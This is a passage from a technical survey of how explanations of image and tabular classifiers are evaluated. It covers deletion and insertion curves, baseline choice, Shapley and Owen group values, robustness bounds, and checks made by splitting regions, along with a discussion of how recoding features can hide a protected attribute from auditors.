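| dog, lead, dog | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| lead, dog, dog | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| average over all orders | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The correct scores do best on deletion but no better than a random order on insertion, because the second dog is inserted too early. A method that searches for the smallest sufficient set of regions would beat them on insertion without estimating the Shapley values more accurately. A low insertion score therefore doesn't show that group scores are wrong.

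In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of baseline affects deletion scores. They scored more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and baselines that included noise, single fixed values, local averages and images that keep only part of the original's frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline, and results were similar on a vision transformer.

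They also prove that the problem arises even in a linear model, which has no interactions. If the test sets a pixel to zero, the output falls by the pixel's value times its weight, so the best deletion order ranks pixels by this product. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and Occlusion all produce that order. If the test instead adds random noise to the pixel, the size of the expected change depends only on the weight, and the best methods are Saliency and SmoothGrad, which rank pixels by the gradient. For example, a pixel with value 0.9 and weight 1 matters more than one with value 0.2 and weight 3 when the test sets pixels to zero (0.9 against 0.6), but only a third as much when it adds noise.

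In a linear model with a zero baseline, each feature's Shapley value is exactly its value times its weight. A Shapley explainer that masks with zeros therefore has an advantage in a deletion test that also masks with zeros, and may lose it in a test that masks differently. A comparison of segmentations should at least state the baselines of the explainer and the test, and keep each the same throughout.

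Insertion rankings were much more stable across eleven baselines, but Picard and colleagues do not take this as a reason to trust them. They measured how far each altered image lies from ordinary images in the network's internal representation. About 80% of an insertion score comes from images far from ordinary ones, while about 80% of a deletion score comes from images close to them. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of filler, so it may mostly reward methods that get the network out of this unusual state quickly. For most baselines, the network confidently predicted some class even on filler alone.

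None of the baselines they tested removed the information in the image while keeping it similar to the network's usual inputs. Their own baseline is an image optimised to make the network's last layer before the output all zeros. It balances these two aims better, but a new one has to be made for each model.

### How much the regions matter to the curves

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) varied both the regions and the filler in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. In their opening example, the ranking of three gradient-based methods depends on the filler and the order of removal. With filler from random training images, Integrated Gradients ranks first when the test starts by removing the most influential regions, and last when it starts with the least influential. With filler generated by a diffusion model, it ranks last in the first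 case and first in the second.

To study the cause without any explanation method, they hid regions in random order and averaged the model's probability for the original class as more regions were hidden. A high average means the model can still classify the photograph from what remains. They tried five ways of filling the hidden regions, three models, 10 to 500 regions, and three kinds of region (squares, SLIC and Segment Anything masks).

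| What changes | Typical change in the average probability (interquartile range) |
|---|---|
| Filler | 0.188 |
| Number of regions | 0.074 |
| Model | 0.055 |
| Shape of the regions | 0.037 |

The choice of filler affects the random-order curve about five times as much as the shape of the regions does, and the number of regions affects it twice as much as shape does. A difference between two segmentations on a deletion curve is therefore hard to attribute to shape when their numbers of regions differ. Region shape could still matter a lot to an explanation, because this experiment measures only how the model reacts to random holes.

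Training also affects the result, because the same mask can disrupt one network much more than another. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks. One lost confidence as grey patches covered the photograph. The other, trained with a more elaborate procedure that used heavily altered images, still predicted the right class confidently when most of the photograph was grey.

They propose symmetric relevance gain (SRG), the area under the curve that removes the least influential regions first minus the area under the curve that removes the most influential first. With a single baseline, the least-influential-first curve passes through the same images as the insertion curve in reverse order, so SRG equals insertion minus deletion. A filler that lowers both curves by the same amount leaves SRG unchanged. In the example with two dogs and a lead, SRG is 0.07 for the exact Shapley values,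 0 for dog-lead-dog and −0.07 for lead-dog-dog, so it ranks the correct scores highest, which insertion alone does not.

SRG gave consistent rankings across 40 combinations of filler, regions and model. Picard and colleagues tested more explanation methods and more baselines, and found that the rankings still depended somewhat on the baseline. SRG is probably the better default, but a benchmark that uses it still needs more than one baseline.

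*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) suggests comparing any such curve with two reference curves, one from a random order and one from a brute-force search for the best order. For pixels, the search takes a lot of computation. With ten groups, the 1,024 outputs needed for exact Shapley values already cover every image that any order could pass through, so the best and average curves can be computed without running the model again. In the example, an insertion score of 0.53 is no better than the random average, which is also 0.53, and the best score is 0.60.

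### Localisation when the model uses the background

A localisation score penalises a faithful map when the classifier relies on an object's surroundings, such as the road under a car. Rashid and colleagues state that, to avoid this problem, the outlined object should ideally be a set G for which the model's output on G alone equals its output on the complete image, v(G) = v(N).

Testing the condition takes one model call per image, but it is not quite enough, because the road alone might also produce the full output, and half of the credit would then belong outside the outline. A fairer test treats the object and its surroundings as two players in a game. Suppose that, relative to the fully masked image, the output is 0.5 for the car alone, 0.3 for the surroundings alone, and 0.9 for the complete photograph. The car's group value is the average of 0.5 and 0.9 − 0.3, which is 0.55, and the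 surroundings get 0.35. About 39% of the output therefore belongs outside the outline, so a map that puts all the credit inside it is wrong for this photograph, even if its IoU is high.

The two-player game takes four model calls. A benchmark could run it on every image and report localisation separately for images where the object's value is close to the whole output. The object's value still depends on the baseline, and a car cut out on a grey background is an unusual picture.

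### Known answers and opinions

Artificial models avoid these difficulties because the researcher knows the correct scores. But an additive model such as ShapBPT's tests only how fast a method finds the object. Models with interactions, such as the lenient and strict dog classifiers, test whether a method divides shared evidence correctly. Neither kind can show how a trained network responds to a partly masked image, such as half a dog next to a grey rectangle.

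*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) offers something in between, using artificial images of birds from which a researcher can remove single parts. A network trained on these images is a real network, and a beak can be removed without leaving a grey patch in its place. Comparing the network's outputs with and without a part gives a reference for part-level explanations. However, one comparison per part can miss redundant evidence. Removing only the ear doesn't change the lenient classifier's output, although the ear's Shapley value is 1/3. Computing Shapley values for the parts requires images with many combinations of parts missing. The results may not hold for photographs of real animals.

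Preference studies have no such reference and tend to favour maps that follow an object's outline. HEDGE's test, in which crowd workers guess the classifier's prediction, comes closer to testing understanding. But a person can guess the prediction from a few words that clearly support it, even if the classifier used different ones.

### Why single scores fail on interactions

The theoretical case for groups starts with the fact that scores for single players can't always show how hiding several players changes the output. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when all d players are visible and 0 otherwise, and the players are given any scores that add up to 1. The scores of the hidden players should add up to the drop in output, but hiding any nonempty set of players lowers the output by 1.

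Take a set of players and its complement, the set of all the others. The predicted drops for the two sets add up to 1, but the actual drops add up to 2, so the errors of the two predictions add up to at least 1. Leaving out the empty and the full set, there are 2^(d−1) − 1 such pairs. The total error is therefore at least

$$2^{d-1}-1$$

for Shapley values, Owen values or any other scores that add up to the output. The same bound holds for the lenient classifier, which needs only one player, because there the actual drops for each pair add up to 0. If all d players form one group, the only remaining prediction is that hiding the group lowers the output by 1, and it is exactly right.

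The bound and the number of predictions both double with every added player, so the average error per partial set stays at about 1/2 for two or more players. Suppose a classifier needs all 1,000 pixels of a dog, and a segmentation puts 999 of them in one region and the last in another. Hiding either region lowers the output by 1, but the two regions' scores add up to 1, so the average error is still 1/2. For this kind of model, grouping removes the error only when one group contains the whole interaction.

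The argument also assumes that the scores must add up to the output. Without that condition, giving each of 100 players a score of 0.02 instead of 0.01 reduces the average error for the strict classifier to about 0.08. Those scores add up to 2, so they are no longer shares of the prediction, but they are good predictors of the effect of hiding random halves of the input. LIME can assign such scores because its coefficients need not add up to the output.

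The bound also doesn't help in choosing a segmentation, because the error is zero even when the whole photograph is a single group, a grouping that explains nothing. A useful segmentation would merge the players that interact and separate the rest, but colour and edges contain no information about which players interact in the model.

### What a group value keeps and a sum does not

Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, use credit models to argue for group values. Their main requirement is that a group's score should not depend on how its information is encoded. In their example, a logistic model has one column for payments up to three months late, one for payments more than three months late, and one for income. A client has values of 0, 40 and 20, and the baseline is 0 for all three. Either the 40 late payments or the income alone brings the output to nearly 1, so the Shapley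 values of the two payment columns sum to about 1/2, and income has the other half.

A second lender might record the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. The client's values become 40, 40 and 20, and the model's formula can be adjusted to keep every prediction the same. (The paper lists 20 for all three, which leads to the same scores.) Any of the three columns is then enough alone, so the sum of the payment columns' values rises to about 2/3. When both payment columns are masked together, their group value is 1/2 for either lender.

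Rewriting a group's columns does not change the group's value, because that value uses only outputs in which the columns all have the client's values or all have the baseline values, and rewriting leaves those outputs unchanged. The theorem covers any rewriting that can be undone, provided the lender rewrites the baseline in the same way and doesn't mix columns from different groups. For example, an image region's group value is the same whether the file stores red, green and blue or brightness and colour. The theorem does not cover moving the region's border.

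Chen and colleagues also require a group's score not to fall when its risk rises. In another of their models, two payment features raise the risk of default and a third feature lowers it. When the first payment feature rises from 2 to 4, the summed Shapley value of the two falls from 1.33 to 1.16, which they call absurd. The group value stays at about 1.00. The sum falls because the model's output is already close to 1 and the scores must add up to it. The larger payment feature can now outweigh the protective feature on its own, so the protective feature's score shrinks from −0.33 to −0.16, and the payment features lose the same amount. The sum is correct for the features taken singly, but it is misleading as a measure of late payments in general, which is how a loan officer would read it.

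In a test on a real credit dataset with ten features, one client's payment was moved from 30–59 days late to 60–89 days late. The total score of the three late-payment features fell under Shapley values and Integrated Gradients but not under Owen values. This example covers only one client, but the theorem for group values applies to every client under any model in which the longer delay always means more risk.

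In all these examples, the groups are given. *Why Groups Matter* recommends grouping features that describe the same characteristic in the same unit, such as counts of late payments. Pixels all have the same unit, but a segmentation algorithm has to estimate which of them describe the same characteristic.

### Small changes with the groups held fixed

Robustness results limit how much the scores can change when the input or the model changes a little. Lin and colleagues derive such limits for Shapley values and several other methods, and extend them to groups in an appendix. Suppose the masked content comes from a fixed baseline and the output never changes faster than L times the change in the input. With g groups, the vectors Φ of group scores satisfy

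$$\lVert\Phi(f,x)-\Phi(f,x')\rVert_2\le 2\sqrt g\,L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2,\qquad \lVert\Phi(f,x)-\Phi(f',x)\rVert_2\le 2\sqrt g\,\max|f-f'|$$

for two inputs x and x′ of one model f, and for two models f and f′ on one input. The maximum runs over all possible inputs, including unrealistic ones.

The factor 2√g comes from the definition of each score as an average of differences between two outputs. If no output changes by more than δ, no score changes by more than 2δ, and the length of a vector of g such changes is at most 2δ√g. For two models whose outputs never differ by more than 0.01, the limit is 0.06 with 9 groups and 0.28 with 196 patches. With the 50,176 pixels of a 224×224 image as players, the limit is 4.48, which barely constrains scores that add up to at most 1.

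Fewer groups thus give a tighter guarantee. Lin and colleagues note that their limits are conservative, because L describes the steepest change anywhere in the input space. In a test with four features and a logistic model, where they could calculate L, the observed changes stayed well below the limit. They also found that networks trained with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower L, had more stable Shapley scores. For images, the players were square patches of 4×4 or 16×16 pixels. On the largest images, strong weight decay could also reduce accuracy.

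A method that gave every model the same map would satisfy an upper limit on how much the map can change, so Lin and colleagues also randomised networks layer by layer. On a table of wine measurements, the correlation between scores before and after randomisation fell to nearly zero for the methods that remove features, but stayed around 0.5 for Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. For a grouped map, this check works better on the group scores than on the picture. ShapBPT, for example, derives its regions from the photograph alone, so their outlines can remain in the map even after every layer of the network has been randomised.

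All these guarantees assume fixed groups, and no guarantee of this form can cover a change of groups. When the first cut moved in the photograph of three identical dogs, the partition explainer's scores changed, although the right-hand sides of both inequalities were 0. If an explainer segments every image anew, its scores can change in the same way when slight noise makes the algorithm merge a different pair of regions.

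### Ages and races recoded

The most systematic evidence on how changing the units affects Shapley explanations comes from tabular data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of census records from Virginia. The first, with 46,144 people and 8 features, was used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The second, with 25,524 people and 16 features, was used to predict whether someone has public health insurance. The models were XGBoost ensembles of decision trees, and most features were split into yes-or-no columns, one per category.

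The first experiments sorted ages into a few ranges and trained a new model each time. Age could move as many as 20 places in the ranking of features for a person, and it often dropped three to five places where it had been the most important feature. Merging racial categories lowered the average score of race. Part of this change may reflect a real difference between the models, since a model that receives only "under 50" can use age less than one that receives the exact number.

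The second set of experiments kept the model and changed only what the explainer received, simulating a company that wants to hide its use of a protected feature from an auditor. For one person, replacing age with the median of one of twelve equal ranges moved it from first to fifth place in the importance ranking. A search over 300 candidate sets of age ranges then looked for those that lowered age's rank most. It mostly beat ranges of equal width, although its advantage over the unaltered ages shrank as the number of ranges grew. Merging White with Black and Asian with Other made race far less important in both tables, and nearly irrelevant in the insurance data.

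Hwang and colleagues required the altered explanations to remain faithful, meaning that the scores add up to a total that gives the originally predicted class. With two age ranges, this held for 88.6% of people in the income data and 94.4% in the insurance data. With seven ranges, it held for 94.6% and 97.4%, and with merged races for at least 98%. But SHAP's scores always add up to the model's output for the input the explainer receives. The measure therefore shows only whether the recoding changed the predicted class, and it cannot detect that age has dropped in the ranking.

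These results apply only partly to image segments. Rounding an age changes the model's input even when no feature is masked, while a new segmentation changes only the masked copies of a photograph. The results therefore don't measure how far a region's score can move. Race is a closer parallel because Hwang and colleagues add up the scores of its yes-or-no columns. Merging categories therefore also reduces the number of players, and the sum can change for that reason alone, as with the dog's head. Masking all the race columns together to compute one group value would remove this part of the effect.

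The same attack works with segmentations. Someone who can choose among ten segmentations can compute all ten maps and publish the one in which an embarrassing region, such as a hospital's logo on an X-ray, ranks lowest. All ten maps have the correct total, so checking the total won't expose the choice. An auditor can guard against this by fixing the segmentation before anyone sees the scores, or by splitting a few groups and recomputing.

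### Splitting a group and recomputing

Suppose a classifier's output depends only on the dog and its lead in a photograph. The explanation has one region for the dog and one for the lead. To check the dog's score, the user splits its region into front and rear halves of equal area and runs the model on the new coalitions.

| Visible | Output |
|---|---|
| nothing, or the lead only | 0 |
| front | 0.2 |
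| rear | 0.1 |
| front and rear | 0.4 |
| front and lead | 0.2 |
| rear and lead | 0.1 |
| front, rear and lead | 0.7 |

The Shapley values before and after the split are as follows.

| Region | Dog as one region | Dog in two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Front | – | 0.35 |
| Rear | – | 0.25 |
| Dog in total | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Lead | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The halves add up to 0.60, while the whole dog had 0.55. Interactions explain the gap of 0.05. Consider an interaction term d(T) that involves both halves and r other groups. Before the split, the dog is one of r + 1 groups that share the term, and afterwards it is two of r + 2. Terms that involve only one half do not change. The gap is therefore

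$$\Phi_{\text{front}}+\Phi_{\text{rear}}-\Phi_{\text{dog}}=\sum_{T}d(T)\,\frac{r}{(r+1)(r+2)}$$

where T runs over all sets that contain both halves. The fraction is 0 for r = 0, 1/6 for r = 1 or 2, and smaller for larger r. In the example, the only such term with r > 0 is the one for front, rear and lead, which is 0.3, and a sixth of it is 0.05. The lead matters to this classifier only when the whole dog is in view.

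A gap means that the score depends on how many pieces the user cuts the region into, because the region works together with something outside it. The other groups' scores change only if they share a term with both halves, so the lead's fall from 0.15 to 0.10 shows that it is the partner here. The sign of the gap is less informative. Splitting the head into ear and muzzle gives a positive gap of 1/6 both for the lenient dog classifier, where the pieces can replace each other, and for the strict one, which requires them all. A negative gap can arise when something outside cancels the whole object's effect. If the output is 0.7 for a complete dog and drops to 0 when a cat is also visible, splitting the dog in two lowers its total from 0.35 to 0.23.

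Splitting a group in two can leave its total score unchanged even when there are interactions. Interactions between only the two halves never change the total, and neither do interactions between one half and any number of other groups. Interactions that involve both halves and at least one other group can change it, but they can also cancel out. A split that leaves the total unchanged and gives the entire score to one half is still useful. It shows that the original region combined evidence with something irrelevant, such as a sheep with a strip of meadow, and that the finer map is better.

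To test a block by splitting it, the user has to treat the blocks as a flat list of players, with the halves as separate players after the split, and compute Shapley values before and after. Owen values don't work for this test, because the halves' values add up to the block's value in every model. Here the front gets 0.325 and the rear 0.225, which add up to 0.55. The partition explainer's values add up for the same reason, so splitting a block within its own tree doesn't show whether the grouping follows the model.

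With exact calculation, splitting one of g groups in two requires 2^g new model calls, because the outputs with the two halves together are already available. For ten groups this is 1,024 calls. If the explainer samples coalitions, the user should repeat the calculation a few times, because a gap of 0.05 could be sampling noise when each score varies by 0.05 between runs.

The same numbers can also be used to test scores that an explainer has spread over pixels. Rashid and colleagues assume that neighbouring areas of similar colour and coherent shape probably have similar Shapley values. Spreading the dog's 0.55 evenly gives each half 0.275, but recomputing the values for the two halves gives 0.35 and 0.25. The difference is moderate, and a reader who treats the dog as one unit loses little. But no single pixel of the dog has an effect of 0.55 divided by the number of pixels. Hiding the front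 half alone lowers the output by 0.6, which is more than the score of the entire dog.

Repeated splitting stops being informative once the pieces are too small for the model to recognise, because the gap then reflects how the model handles scraps of an image. The user can stop at the smallest pieces the model still responds to. They should also try more than one cut, since separating the dog's head from its body may give a different gap from separating its front from its rear.
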